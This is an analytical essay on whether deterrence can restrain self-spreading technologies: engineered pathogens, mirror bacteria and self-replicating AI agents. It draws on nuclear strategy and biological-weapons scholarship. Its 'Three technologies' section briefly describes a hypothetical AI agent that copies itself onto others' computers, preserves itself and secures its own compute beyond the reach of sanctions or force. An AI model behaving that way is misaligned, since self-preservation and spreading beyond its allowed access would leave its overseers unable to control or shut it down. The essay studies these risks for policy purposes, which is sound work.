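# Can deterrence work for technologies that spread by themselves? Engineered pathogens, mirror organisms and replicating AI agents

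## What deterrence requires and how self-spreading technologies differ

Deterrence means keeping rivals from acting by convincing them that the act would do them more harm than good. The idea began in criminology. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham supposed that criminals were rational enough to weigh punishment against profit, and he proposed the word "determent" for the discouraging effect of punishment. Military planners adopted the idea in the twentieth century, and during the Cold War it became the standard explanation of how the United States and the Soviet Union, each able to destroy the other, avoided a direct war.

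It is much less clear whether deterrence can do the same for technologies that spread by themselves. These technologies copy themselves after release, so they can keep spreading without further effort from whoever released them. Engineered viruses could do this in human bodies, as could mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical bacteria made of mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. AI agents might do it on other people's computers. Unlike a missile, which explodes once at its target, a self-spreading technology may spread further than its owner wants and harm the owner too.

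### Punishment, denial and the second strike

Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, writes in the 2020 *Netherlands Annual Review of Military Studies* that deterrence works when one party persuades another that a particular step would probably bring more losses than gains. Persuasion is the hard part, because a threat deters only if the other side notices and believes it. In the same volume, Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders had decided that they had to act and wrongly convinced themselves that they could win a war against the United States.

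Deterrence can work by punishment, which threatens retaliation against whoever commits an act, or by denial, which makes the act unlikely to achieve its aim. For example, a state can promise to bomb an invader's cities (punishment) or station an army across the invasion route (denial). Mazarr notes that most classic studies rate denial as more reliable. An aggressor can see an army in its way, but it can always hope that the defender will not carry out a punishment that risks a wider war.

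Nuclear strategists turned to punishment anyway, because denial looked hopeless. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government that no shelter would protect people on a large scale, and that the best answer to a German bomb was the threat of a British one. In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that even the winner of a nuclear war would suffer more destruction than any defeated nation in history, so a state's first task was to make sure that it could retaliate.

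A nuclear force may fail to deter an attack if the attack could destroy it. In 1941 the US Army parked its best bombers wing tip to wing tip at Clark Air Base in the Philippines, hoping to deter Japan, but Japan struck first and caught them on the ground. *Nuclear Deterrence*, a set of 2025 lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101, uses the episode to show how a vulnerable force can invite the attack it is meant to prevent. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) made the same point about hydrogen bombs. A journalist had written that ten obsolete American bombers, each carrying a hydrogen bomb, would make a Soviet attack insane even if the Soviets had ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that, even if the ten bombers were dispersed and sheltered, the chance of one surviving such an attack was about one in a million.

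He argued that deterrence requires "a capability to strike second", and he set out six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents. It must survive the enemy's attack, and its commanders must be able to decide on a reply and transmit the order. The weapons must then reach enemy territory, get through the air defences and destroy their targets despite any civil defence. Missile submarines, which are very hard to find, eventually cleared most of these hurdles for both superpowers.

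Once both sides had such forces, they lived in mutual vulnerability: each could ruin the other, and neither could protect itself. Donald Brennan, an analyst who hated the policy, coined its familiar name, mutual assured destruction or MAD, as an insult in 1969. The policy came from Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, whose staff wanted enough weapons to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy half of Soviet industry and 20 to 25 percent of the population. But in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), McNamara's aide William Kaufmann calls the doctrine "a white lie", meant mainly to fend off the Air Force's requests for more missiles. American planners never stopped aiming at military targets, and from the 1970s they prepared limited strikes as well. Mutual vulnerability therefore describes the two sides' situation better than it describes American war plans.

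### What the nuclear case relies on

Nuclear deterrence depends on five conditions. Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist who studied biological weapons, covers most of them when he explains why such weapons are a poor substitute for nuclear ones.

- **A known attacker.** Early-warning systems can track bombers and missiles back to the country that launched them. Disease carries no such return address. As Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, recounts, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released biological agents on a dozen occasions in the early 1990s. The strains were harmless, and nobody noticed until the cult's leaders stood trial years later.
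- **An aimed and controllable reply.** Weapons scientists can calculate what a given nuclear explosion will do to a given target. The effects of a germ weapon are delayed and variable, and nobody can test them realistically without experimenting on people.
- **A reply that survives the first blow.** Submarines provide this for nuclear powers. A germ arsenal usually depends on secrecy for its protection, and a single defector can end the secrecy.
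- **A rival who weighs costs.** The rival need not share the defender's values, but it must have something to lose and must see the punishment coming.
- **Few holders.** Only a handful of states have nuclear weapons. In 1993 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, estimated that more than 100 had the capability to develop biological ones. Each additional holder is another government that might misjudge, and another suspect after an anonymous attack.

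The conditions also depend on one another. Having many possible culprits makes it harder to identify the right one, and even precisely targeted retaliation is useless against the wrong country. Geis and Hailes (2016), in *Deterring Emergent Technologies*, tested attribution in war games in which the United States and its allies suffered hostile acts of uncertain origin. Although the players had enough information to work out who was responsible, the vast majority blamed the wrong actor.

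### The calculation in one line

A single inequality can hold most of this. An attacker holds back when

B < pC + S

where B is the gain the attacker expects, p is the chance that someone identifies and punishes the attacker, C is the cost of that punishment, and S is blowback, the harm from a weapon that returns to the side that used it. All four are the attacker's own estimates, so a defender who is certain to retaliate but whom nobody believes has a low p. Denial works on the other side of the inequality, by shrinking B.

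Geis and Hailes build a similar expression from John Mearsheimer's book *Conventional Deterrence*. They multiply the value of success by its probability, subtract the cost of failure multiplied by its probability, and count the actor as deterred if the result is below zero. A separate term for blowback, S, is an important addition for self-spreading weapons, because blowback harms the attacker even if nobody identifies them, while the imposed cost, C, requires someone to identify the attacker and then act.

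Two invented cases show the difference. The numbers have no units and measure nothing real; only their relative sizes matter.

| Case | B | p | C | S | Punishment (pC) | Total restraint (pC + S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack | 10 | 0.9 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Contagious pathogen | 10 | 0.3 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 80 |

Both attackers hold back by similar margins, but the nuclear attacker does so entirely out of fear of punishment. (Setting S at zero is a simplification, since fallout drifts.) For the pathogen attacker, 50 of the 80 points come from blowback and only 30 from the defender's threats. Most of this attacker's restraint is therefore self-deterrence, which comes from the harm an attack would do to the attacker even without retaliation.

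The second case therefore looks about as safe as the first, and in one way it is safer. If p fell to zero, the nuclear attacker would go ahead, while the pathogen attacker would still face blowback of 50 against a gain of 10. But S depends on the attacker. A government that believes it has a good vaccine will put S much lower, and so will a group that does not care who dies. If S is zero, the pathogen attacker holds back only while the chance of being identified and punished stays above one in ten. Much of the disagreement about deterring self-spreading weapons is about how large S is for different attackers and whether anyone should count on it.

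### Why spread changes the scale

Epidemiologists measure contagiousness with the basic reproduction number, R0. *Infectious Disease Modeling*, a 2025 review, defines it as the average number of new infections that one infectious person causes in a fully susceptible population. An epidemic is possible if R0 is above 1, but the disease is likely to die out if it is below 1.

Suppose each case of a disease causes three more, so that the first case leads to 3 new cases, those lead to 9, and those to 27. The tenth generation brings 59,049 new cases, for a total of 88,573 including the first. *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics* reports that the nineteenth-century writer Theophil Lotz used a figure of two new cases per case in an early model of smallpox. At that rate, the tenth generation brings only 1,024 new cases. A modest difference in contagiousness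 leads to a much larger difference in the number of cases, although in both examples whoever released the disease directly caused only one infection.

Real outbreaks do not follow such a neat curve for long, because people fall ill, stay at home, become immune or get vaccinated. In *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) warn against treating R0 as a fixed property of a germ. It depends on how people live and mix as well as on biology, and it does not indicate how severe a disease is. Researchers usually estimate it from models instead of measuring it. The course of an outbreak in a particular place depends on the effective reproduction number, which takes existing immunity into account. If each patient would have infected three people but two of them are immune, each causes only one new case and the outbreak stops growing. In a deliberate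 attack, the early generations of cases matter most. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a review of outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War, concentrates on spread from the first cases because much of it often happens before anyone recognises an outbreak.

Anthrax and smallpox show what this means for strategy. People catch anthrax from spores or from infected animals and animal products. According to the State of Maine's public-health page *Anthrax*, they do not catch it from each other, though doctors have recorded a very small number of exceptions. Even so, the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that one attack could cause as many as 3 million casualties. But the number of victims depends on how much the attacker releases and where the wind takes it, and the attack is largely over once the cloud has passed. An attacker far enough upwind has little to fear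 from it. In the inequality, anthrax is close to the pathogen case with S at zero, where deterrence depends entirely on punishment.

Unlike anthrax, smallpox spreads readily from person to person, so a release in one city can reach any country that the city's travellers visit, including the attacker's own. Both diseases are called bioweapons, but arguments about deterrence that treat them alike tend to reach the wrong conclusions. A state's willingness to build anthrax weapons is weak evidence about whether it would have risked smallpox.

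### Three technologies

A pandemic-potential pathogen is a disease agent contagious and harmful enough to cause a worldwide epidemic. Such pathogens arise naturally, but the newer worry is that people could engineer one against which existing immunity and vaccines offer little protection. Pathogens are the only one of the three technologies with a military history. States have developed smallpox and plague as weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons.

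Mirror bacteria are hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little resistance to mirror bacteria. The bacteria could also persist in soil and water without a human host. It is hard to see what gain would justify releasing them, and no country could expect to be spared. In the inequality, B is therefore very small and S is very large, so a deliberate attack by a state looks unlikely. The main worries are reckless or suicidal actors and mistakes.

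A replicating AI agent is an AI system that can copy itself to new computers and keep running there without human help. As with a pathogen's R0, the population grows if each copy starts, on average, more than one lasting copy before someone shuts it down. The agent might itself be the party to deter. A state or criminal group that releases an agent is an ordinary target for threats, but an agent acting on its own may not be. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence needs an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour, and that an uncontrolled, self-preserving AI is unlikely to share those incentives. This argument is not conclusive, because a system that tries to preserve itself does have something to lose, unlike a virus. The paper's stronger argument is the practical one that once an AI can replicate and secure its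 own computing power, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force may no longer reach it.

### Use, development and accidents

"Deterring" a dangerous technology can mean stopping its use, stopping its development or preventing accidents. A policy that serves one of these aims may not help with another, or may make it harder to achieve.

Deterring use is the classic nuclear problem. Both sides know the weapon exists, and the threat is meant to keep its owner from using it. The inequality describes this aim directly.

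Deterring development means stopping a rival from getting the technology. Geis and Hailes list it as a separate element of denial. For AI, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states would deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Here p is the chance of detecting a project in time rather than the chance of tracing an attack, and detection can be just as hard. Koblentz points out that the equipment and skills for making biological weapons are virtually identical to those used in defensive programmes and civilian industry, so an inspector who finds a suspicious laboratory may still not know what it is for. One large advantage of deterring development is that it can succeed before there is anything to release.

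Accidents are different because nobody decides to cause them. Geis and Hailes report that in 2000 Australian scientists modifying a mouse virus for a peaceful purpose accidentally created a strain that killed even vaccinated mice. The virus stayed in the laboratory, but no threat of retaliation would have prevented its creation, since the researchers did not know what they were about to make. Threats can influence only earlier choices, such as whether to do an experiment and how much to spend on containment.

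Readiness to retaliate can make accidents more likely. Wohlstetter saw this with bombers. Keeping more armed aircraft in the air helped the force survive a surprise attack, but it also raised the risk of a crash with a hydrogen bomb on board. A state that kept a contagious pathogen ready for retaliation would face a worse version of that trade-off, because an escaped pathogen could keep spreading after the accident.

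## The case that a weapon its owner cannot control cannot deter

A state that keeps a contagious pathogen for retaliation has to convince its rivals that it would release it. The bioethicists Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that no government that cares about its own survival could convince them. The risk that the disease will spread back to the state that released it restrains a retaliator as well as an attacker, and the attacker can see this. Their essay appears in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Paxton, 2024), a collection from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation. It covers only the worst pandemic-potential pathogens that scientists might engineer in future.

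### From use to stockpile

A state might want such a pathogen to attack an enemy, to deter one or to keep up with a rival's programme. Curran and Eyal argue that none of these reasons is sound.

A state that attacked with a pathogen contagious enough to devastate a distant country would usually end up infecting its own citizens and leaders. Covid-19, though much milder than such a pathogen, gives some idea of how far a contagious disease can reach into a powerful state. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* recounts that it killed more than a million people in the United States and forced the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt to evacuate most of its crew. The attacker's allies would also be in danger, so they would be unlikely to approve. Even a ruthless government would have reason not to use such a weapon, as long as its leaders wanted to stay alive.

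Deterrence then fails, because once other states understand why the owner would not want to release the pathogen, they have little reason to believe the owner's threat to do so.

That removes the reason for an arms race. States usually match a rival's weapons because they fear what the rival could do to them if they had none. But if using its pathogen would be too dangerous for the rival, a state without one is no worse off. A stockpile would also not help against a lone individual with a dangerous pathogen, because that person would know the government could not use its own against them.

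That leaves only the risks that the pathogen escapes, terrorists get hold of it, or other states copy the programme. Curran and Eyal conclude that states gain nothing from developing and stockpiling these weapons. Each step in their argument depends on the one before, so if a state could release a pathogen without suffering much itself, the conclusions about deterrence and arms races would fail too.

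### A reply that would only add to the damage

A two-move game shows why the threat is hard to believe. State A decides whether to release a pathogen, and State B then decides whether to release its own in response. Each release does 50 units of harm to the target and 40 to the releaser through blowback, and A expects to gain 10 units from attacking. The numbers are again invented.

| Outcome | Result for A | Result for B |
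|---|---|---|
| A does not attack | 0 | 0 |
| A attacks, B does not reply | 10 − 40 = −30 | −50 |
| A attacks, B replies in kind | 10 − 40 − 50 = −80 | −50 − 40 = −90 |

We can solve the game by starting with the last move. By the time B has to choose, it has already lost 50 and cannot recover it. B would lose another 40 by replying and gain nothing, so it does not reply. A can work this out in advance, so it can ignore the bottom row and compare the other two. It holds back because 0 is better than −30, but it would have made the same choice if B had no pathogen.

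Now suppose that A expects very little blowback, perhaps because it trusts a new vaccine, and puts its losses from blowback at 5 instead of 40. An unanswered attack would leave A with a gain of 5, while a reply from B would leave it at −45, so a believable threat would stop A. B still cannot make one, because it would end up at −90 if it replied and −50 if it did not. B's pathogen therefore fails to deter A when B needs a deterrent.

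Nuclear retaliation has a similar weakness, since it also comes too late to save anyone. But a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack loses little more by firing its surviving missiles, if fallout and further strikes are set aside. Anger, or orders the government issued beforehand, might be enough to make it retaliate. With a pathogen, anger would have to outweigh the prospect of causing a second disaster at home. B could retaliate with bombs or nuclear missiles instead, but then those weapons would be the deterrent and the pathogen would still add nothing.

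The result depends heavily on the 40. If A's attack had already left B in ruins, a second outbreak might not make things much worse, and B's threat would be easier to believe. The game also assumes that B is free to choose at the end and that A knows B will choose rationally. A doomsday mechanism would remove the first assumption, and a reputation for irrationality would weaken the second. Curran and Eyal think the drawbacks of both would usually be too great for a state.

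### Threats that have to stay secret

Koblentz also thinks biological weapons make poor deterrents, but his reasons do not depend on contagion. He was replying to Susan Martin, who argued in 2002 that biological weapons would let even small states deter major powers. Because these weapons are easier to get than nuclear ones, she expected them to affect world politics even more.

His first reason is that the effects of a germ weapon are uncertain. An attacker can reduce the uncertainty by choosing the agent, the place and the moment, but a state retaliating after a surprise attack may not be able to choose them. Its enemy may also have drugs, masks or vaccines. The retaliator might still do terrible damage, but it cannot be sure of doing so, and strategic deterrence requires the attacker to believe that the reply is certain to be unbearable.

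Koblentz doubts that the weapon would do enough harm, while Curran and Eyal expect it to do too much, but both can be true of the same pathogen. In *Biological Weapons and Security Dilemmas* (2010), Malet and Rogers point out that microorganisms mutate quickly, so even an engineered strain is unlikely to work with precision. It could become almost harmless, or it could overcome the vaccines meant to protect the side that released it. A retaliator therefore could not be sure of hurting its enemy or of avoiding harm itself. This uncertainty does weaken Curran and Eyal's case in one respect, because a reckless leader may take the chance if blowback is only probable.

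Koblentz's second reason is secrecy. During the Cold War the superpowers showed off their nuclear forces. Koblentz (2015) explains in *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* that they could do this because seeing a missile did not help the other side defend against it. A state that reveals its germ weapons tells its enemy which vaccines and drugs to stockpile. It also admits to breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. A government that stays silent avoids both problems, but then its rivals do not know there is anything to fear.

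Secrecy seems to have undermined deterrence at least twice. In the late 1960s, North Korea reportedly behaved aggressively because it believed its new chemical and biological weapons would discourage a strong American response. The United States, unaware of the weapons, responded forcefully, and North Korea's leadership moderated its behaviour. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq held back a secret reserve of mobile missiles with chemical and biological warheads. The missile commanders had permission to launch if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership there. Israel and the United States learned of this policy only in 1995, when Iraqi officials revealed it. Both arsenals included chemical weapons, which are not contagious, so the two cases are evidence about secrecy but provide little evidence about contagion.

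Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, who study the history of biological weapons programmes, found that only two countries, the United States and Egypt, ever publicly disclosed a biological weapons capability while they still had it. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), they add that even a rival that knew about a programme would struggle to judge its strength. Countries have rarely stockpiled biological weapons. The larger programmes tended to rely on factories that could produce the agents and fill the weapons when needed, so a rival would have few weapons to count.

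Koblentz accepts that biological weapons might discourage an enemy from using its own, or might add something to a state's overall ability to deter. The first possibility is plausible for anthrax but much less so for a pandemic pathogen, because the two-move game describes exactly this threat to answer one biological attack with another.

### Anthrax, optimists and enthusiasts

Curran and Eyal exempt older biological weapons such as anthrax from their argument, since these bring little blowback. In the game, replacing the pathogen with anthrax reduces B's loss from replying from 40 to almost nothing, which makes the threat believable again.

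Baum (2015) proposed looking for other weapons that could provide deterrence, because he estimated that the world could keep only about 50 nuclear weapons in total without risking nuclear winter, a severe global cooling after a nuclear war. He found non-contagious biological weapons, such as anthrax and ricin, among the most promising. Koblentz (2015) was written as a reply to Baum. Its objections about uncertainty, defences and secrecy all apply to non-contagious weapons, but Curran and Eyal's argument about blowback does not.

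Even for the worst pathogens, the argument applies only to leaders who value their citizens' lives, or at least their own. It can also fail if the alternative is terrible enough. Curran and Eyal concede that a state facing genocide might gain from releasing a pathogen if vaccination protected most of its people.

The leaders must also hold roughly the same beliefs about how the pathogen would spread. A government that trusts its scientists' promise that a new strain will stay in one region will see little blowback to fear, even if the promise is false. Yelena Biberman, a political scientist, writes in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* that experts long considered biological weapons more likely to harm their users than their targets. She argues that gene editing and artificial intelligence are now overcoming many of the obstacles that made such weapons impractical. Curran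 and Eyal doubt that anyone will soon be able to make a pandemic pathogen that attacks only chosen populations, if it is possible at all. They may well be right, but fear of blowback will restrain a government only if it believes this too.

Governments also do not always start weapons programmes for strategic reasons. Cross and Carus describe how influential scientists, including Frederick Banting in Canada and Paul Fildes in Britain, pressed for biological programmes with only vague ideas of their military use. Some programmes had to be given a purpose after they had begun. Cross and Carus agree with Curran and Eyal that a pandemic agent's uncontrollable effects are a reason for any state not to use it. But if programmes start because of enthusiasm and bureaucracy, proving that the weapon has no strategic value may not be enough to prevent them.

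The argument still leaves governments some reason to work with dangerous pathogens. A government that is sure its rival would never release one on purpose may still fear a leak, and so want vaccines and treatments. Developing these requires samples of the pathogens, as Malet and Rogers point out. Rivals may therefore keep suspecting each other even if neither sees any need for a matching stockpile.

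### Telling every government

Curran and Eyal propose explaining all this to every state. The World Health Organization and national agencies could include the message in their routine communications. Other possibilities are international meetings, visits to individual countries, journal articles and a video campaign.

The campaign is meant to raise S, the attacker's own estimate of blowback in the earlier inequality. It can do this without changing the pathogen, because the attacker may have underestimated the danger.

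Other proposals focus on punishment. In the same collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane recommend more openness about biological research, better ways to trace outbreaks and a clear system for holding violators to account. These measures would depend on institutions that are now very weak. The Biological Weapons Convention has an annual budget of $1.5 million and a support unit with three full-time staff. The UN Secretary-General has a mechanism for investigating suspected chemical and biological attacks, but nobody has ever activated it for a biological one.

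Curran and Eyal admit that their idea might seem redundant if these measures would achieve the same thing and also discourage anthrax weapons. They reply that an information campaign would usually be cheaper and could work better against the worst pathogens. A government willing to risk killing its own leaders and citizens is unlikely to change its mind because of sanctions or a trial. This is a good point about deliberate use but a weaker one about development, since a government might build a pathogen with no intention of releasing it, and the risk of exposure and sanctions could then matter a great deal.

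A simpler objection to the proposal is that if the argument is so obvious, governments must already know it, and repeating it will change nothing. Curran and Eyal answer that people sometimes have to hear obvious things before they take them in. Their more interesting answer is that a state can know something without knowing that its rivals know it too. If two governments each understand that releasing a pathogen would be suicidal, but each suspects that the other doesn't, both still have a reason to fear the other's stockpile and perhaps to build their own. A public announcement could then help even if it taught neither government anything new about disease.

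How much such an announcement would help is uncertain, because a rival may hear the argument without accepting it. The essay gives no example of a government persuaded this way, and at least one precedent is discouraging. President Richard Nixon publicly cited the potentially uncontrollable consequences of biological weapons when he renounced them in 1969, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme soon afterwards.

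Some other specialists favour persuasion. Participants in a 2023 NTI workshop suggested publicising that biological weapons are complicated and unpredictable. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies why weapons programmes fail, proposes emphasising how hard the weapons are to develop and how poorly their benefits compare with their costs. She warns against claiming that weak defences are strong, because that could encourage the programmes it was meant to discourage.

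Publicity can also interest terrorists in these weapons. Malet and Rogers quote Ayman al-Zawahiri, a co-founder of al-Qaeda, who wrote that his group noticed biological weapons only after its enemies kept expressing concern about how simple they were to produce. A warning about blowback is less inviting than that, but it is meant for governments, and a group that wants to kill as many people as possible might see it as a recommendation.

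## The case that fear of shared ruin can still deter

If a state's only choices are to release a contagious pathogen or do nothing, it will usually do nothing, and its rivals know this. But a state can also create a risk of release and leave the result to chance. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) developed this idea for nuclear war in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, and called it "the threat that leaves something to chance".

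In one of his examples, one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to capsize it unless the other rows. The threat is hard to believe, because he would drown too. But if he starts rocking the boat, the other has good reason to worry, because it may capsize even if he doesn't mean it to.

Schelling thought that a similar risk helped to restrain the Soviet Union. Even if Soviet leaders doubted that an American president would start a nuclear war over a minor act of aggression, any such act would raise tension and put both sides' forces on alert. A false alarm or a panicking officer could then start a war that nobody wanted. This kind of threat remains credible after a crisis ends without war, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette gives no reason to think the next round is safer.

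The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) relied on this reasoning. It threatened to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a war in Europe, although doing so would have devastated Europe. Henry Rowen's introduction to *Getting MAD* (Sokolski, 2004) explains that Soviet leaders might have feared an unplanned slide into nuclear war more than a deliberate American decision to start one. Nobody can be sure that this fear prevented a Soviet invasion, since Soviet leaders may never have intended to invade.

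### How large the risk has to be

Suppose one state makes a demand of another and puts its stock of a contagious pathogen on alert. Each week of alert carries some chance of a release, in which each side would lose 1,000 units (all numbers here are invented). The target would lose 20 by giving way, and the threatening state would lose 30 by dropping its demand. Either side might accept a small chance of ruin to avoid these much smaller losses, though neither would accept certain ruin.

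| Weekly chance of release | Expected loss to each side | Target (stake 20) | Threatener (stake 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | Holds out | Can afford the risk, but gains nothing |
| 2.5% | 25 | Gives way | Can afford the risk |
| 5% | 50 | Would give way | Cannot afford the risk |

The target gives in if holding out for another week carries an expected loss of more than 20, which requires a risk above 2%. The threatener can accept an expected loss of up to 30, so the risk has to stay below 3%. The threat works when the risk is between 2% and 3%, even though the threatener would never choose to release the pathogen.

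This window exists only because the threatener cares more about the dispute than the target does. If the stakes were reversed, the threatener would need a risk above 3% to move the target but could accept at most 2%. The window also shrinks as the weapon becomes more destructive. If the harm to each side from a release were 100,000, the risk would have to lie between 0.02% and 0.03%, so threats with the most destructive pathogens would require the most precise control over the risk.

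Delay is dangerous too. A weekly risk of 2.5% adds up to almost 10% over four weeks. For a threatener that wanted to save 30, that is an expected loss of about 96. Yet each side may keep going because it expects the other to give way next week, a situation Schelling calls a war of nerves.

The threatener can accept a much larger risk of disaster if the danger begins only after the target defies it. Schelling puts the upper limit on that risk at (1 − P)/(P × Y), where P is the chance that the target defies the threat and Y is the threatener's loss from disaster divided by its gain from success, both measured against dropping its demand. Here success would leave the threatener 30 better off and a release would leave it 970 worse off, so Y is about 32. If P is 10%, the limit is about 28%, because the threatener will probably never have to run the risk. But it must commit itself beforehand to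 starting the danger if defied. Once defied, it may prefer to back down, so its rivals have the same reason to doubt the threat as before.

### Whether a spreading weapon allows such a risk

Schelling describes a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The threat can work because driving faster gradually makes a crash more likely. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would have no usable threat.

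A government has some ways to raise the risk of releasing a contagious pathogen gradually. It could move stocks out of secure storage or let junior commanders decide when to use them, and it could reverse either step if the target gave way. But nobody could tell whether such a step created a weekly risk of release of 2.5%, 0.1% or 10%. Schelling did not think nuclear risks could be measured either. He compared the brink of war to an irregular slope on which neither the climber nor the onlookers know exactly how likely a fall is.

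The target must also notice the danger. A rival can see bombers taking off, but the secrecy that usually surrounds germ weapons would hide the danger they create.

After a release, the owner can no longer withdraw the risk. Schelling valued limited war partly because it leaves an intermediate stage in which the enemy can reduce the danger by pulling back or settling. A state that has fired one missile can still decide not to fire another, but it cannot call back an infection already spreading between cities. Giving way would not protect the target, so the outbreak would give it no reason to do so. Countries outside the dispute would also be in danger, and would have good reason to turn against whoever had caused it.

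The idea is more plausible if nobody tries to adjust the risk. An army that invades a country with a stock of pandemic pathogens might cause a release by damaging a laboratory or driving its staff to desperation. The invader would have to consider this risk even if it was sure that the government would never order a release. Schelling points out that such a threat can exist whether or not anyone intends it. But it deters only rivals who know about the stockpile, and the pathogens could also leak in peacetime.

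### The doomsday machine

A government that might lose its nerve could hand the decision to a machine. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, imagined one in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. In the passage reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he supposes that $10 billion would buy a device able to destroy all human life. Its builders bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer with hundreds of sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs explode on American soil, the computer sets it off.

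A paper from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn helped found, lists the six qualities he wanted in a deterrent. It should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents and controllable. The machine looks excellent by the first few standards. Kahn wrote that, apart from problems such as coding errors, it would seem to be the ideal way to deter a direct attack.

He rejected it because it was not controllable enough. If deterrence failed, the machine would kill too many people, too automatically. He also objected to giving leaders control over it, because no country would want to spend billions to give a few individuals the power to end the world. He thought most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions close to surrender.

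Kahn also considered a version that would punish lesser offences. The United States would publish a list of forbidden Soviet acts and program the computer to blow up the world if it detected one. The Soviet Union would then rush to build its own machine and publish its own list, and the first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side's machine.

With a third device, the Homicide Pact Machine, each side would automatically destroy the other if deterrence failed. This is close to mutual assured destruction, which Donald Brennan opposed for much the same reason that Kahn rejected the doomsday machine. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Brennan thought it wrong to build a system that would deliberately kill millions of civilians if it failed. Kahn thought practical people would find the pact less bizarre because they would at least be killed by the enemy's weapons instead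 of their own. By that standard, a pandemic pathogen is closer to the doomsday machine, since it would also kill the people of the country that released it.

The pathogen would be frightening and might be cheap. Koblentz cites a 1991 American intelligence estimate that Iraq's whole biological weapons programme had cost $100–200 million, though Iraq was not building anything like a doomsday weapon. The pathogen would do badly on Kahn's other standards, because its owner would probably keep it secret, it could escape by accident, and nobody could control it afterwards.

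Curran and Eyal accept that a doomsday mechanism could in principle make a rational state's threat believable. If everyone knew that a certain kind of aggression would automatically release the pathogen, the state's reluctance to release it would no longer matter. But a single false alarm could then destroy the state. No state has an error-proof warning system, so any real mechanism would need an off switch. Rivals who knew about the switch would expect a rational government to use it, so they would no longer believe the threat.

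Schelling's argument suggests a partial way out, because an off switch may fail or its owner may reach it too late. In the example above, a 2.5% chance of such a failure would be enough to deter a rival with a stake of 20. But the owner would face the same risk at every false alarm. After ten false alarms, the chance that the owner had already released the pathogen would be about 22%. Schelling similarly notes that a guard dog readier to bite burglars may also be readier to bite innocent passers-by.

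A mechanism for responding to germ attacks would probably have many false alarms. Koblentz notes that the early symptoms of most of the relevant diseases are not distinctive, so a natural outbreak might set it off. A third party could also stage an attack to make two enemies fight, as some strategists feared in the 1960s when nuclear weapons were spreading.

Kahn was surprised by how unanimously people rejected his doomsday machine. He thought this was partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both had a great deal to lose and were fairly content with the world as it was. That explanation is less reassuring for biological weapons, which Koblentz expects to attract mainly states that are deeply dissatisfied with their position.

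### A reputation for irrationality

A government might also make a suicidal threat believable by seeming mad. In an example from a History News Network article, two people stand at the edge of a cliff, and either wins a prize if the other gives in first. A threat to jump is hard to believe, but one of them can dance closer and closer to the edge. He then only has to show that he will accept a greater risk of falling than his opponent will. In such a contest, according to the article, madness "can be wickedly rational."

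Curran and Eyal discuss a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a burglar threatens to shoot a homeowner's child unless she opens her safe. She takes a pill that makes her irrational and tells him to go ahead, and to shoot another child too. Taking the pill was rational because the burglar may now conclude that threats are pointless and leave.

Governments have no such pill. According to Curran and Eyal, a state could convince others that it did not care about its own people only by behaving recklessly for many years, which would do it great damage. It might try to limit the damage by making only a small share of its decisions at random. But it would have to do its citizens serious harm to persuade anyone that it was willing to let huge numbers of them die, and strange decisions about trivial matters would not be enough.

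This is a convincing argument against acquiring such a reputation on purpose. It is less reassuring about a government that already has one, and Curran and Eyal allow that a very few states might be willing to accept the drawbacks. Even then, the reputation could backfire. Parfit's burglar can walk away, but a state neighbouring an apparently mad government with a pandemic pathogen may decide to destroy the stockpile before it can be used. Koblentz expects states to lean towards preventive attacks when they fear enemies who seem impossible to deter.

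### Martin's argument from small probabilities

Susan Martin's 2002 defence of biological deterrence, which Koblentz set out to answer, also relied on small probabilities. She thought germ weapons had little use on the battlefield but could protect a state's vital interests. Their effects are less certain than those of nuclear weapons, but an attack could be so destructive that even a small chance of successful retaliation should deter an aggressor. In the numbers used above, a 3% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 30, which outweighs a gain of 20.

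Koblentz replies in part that the enemy may have vaccines, and he cites the American smallpox vaccination campaign before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The armed forces vaccinated more than 500,000 people, but the civilian campaign, which aimed for 440,000, had reached fewer than 40,000 by late 2003. The example gives Martin some support, because it shows how exposed civilians can remain even when a government sees a threat coming.

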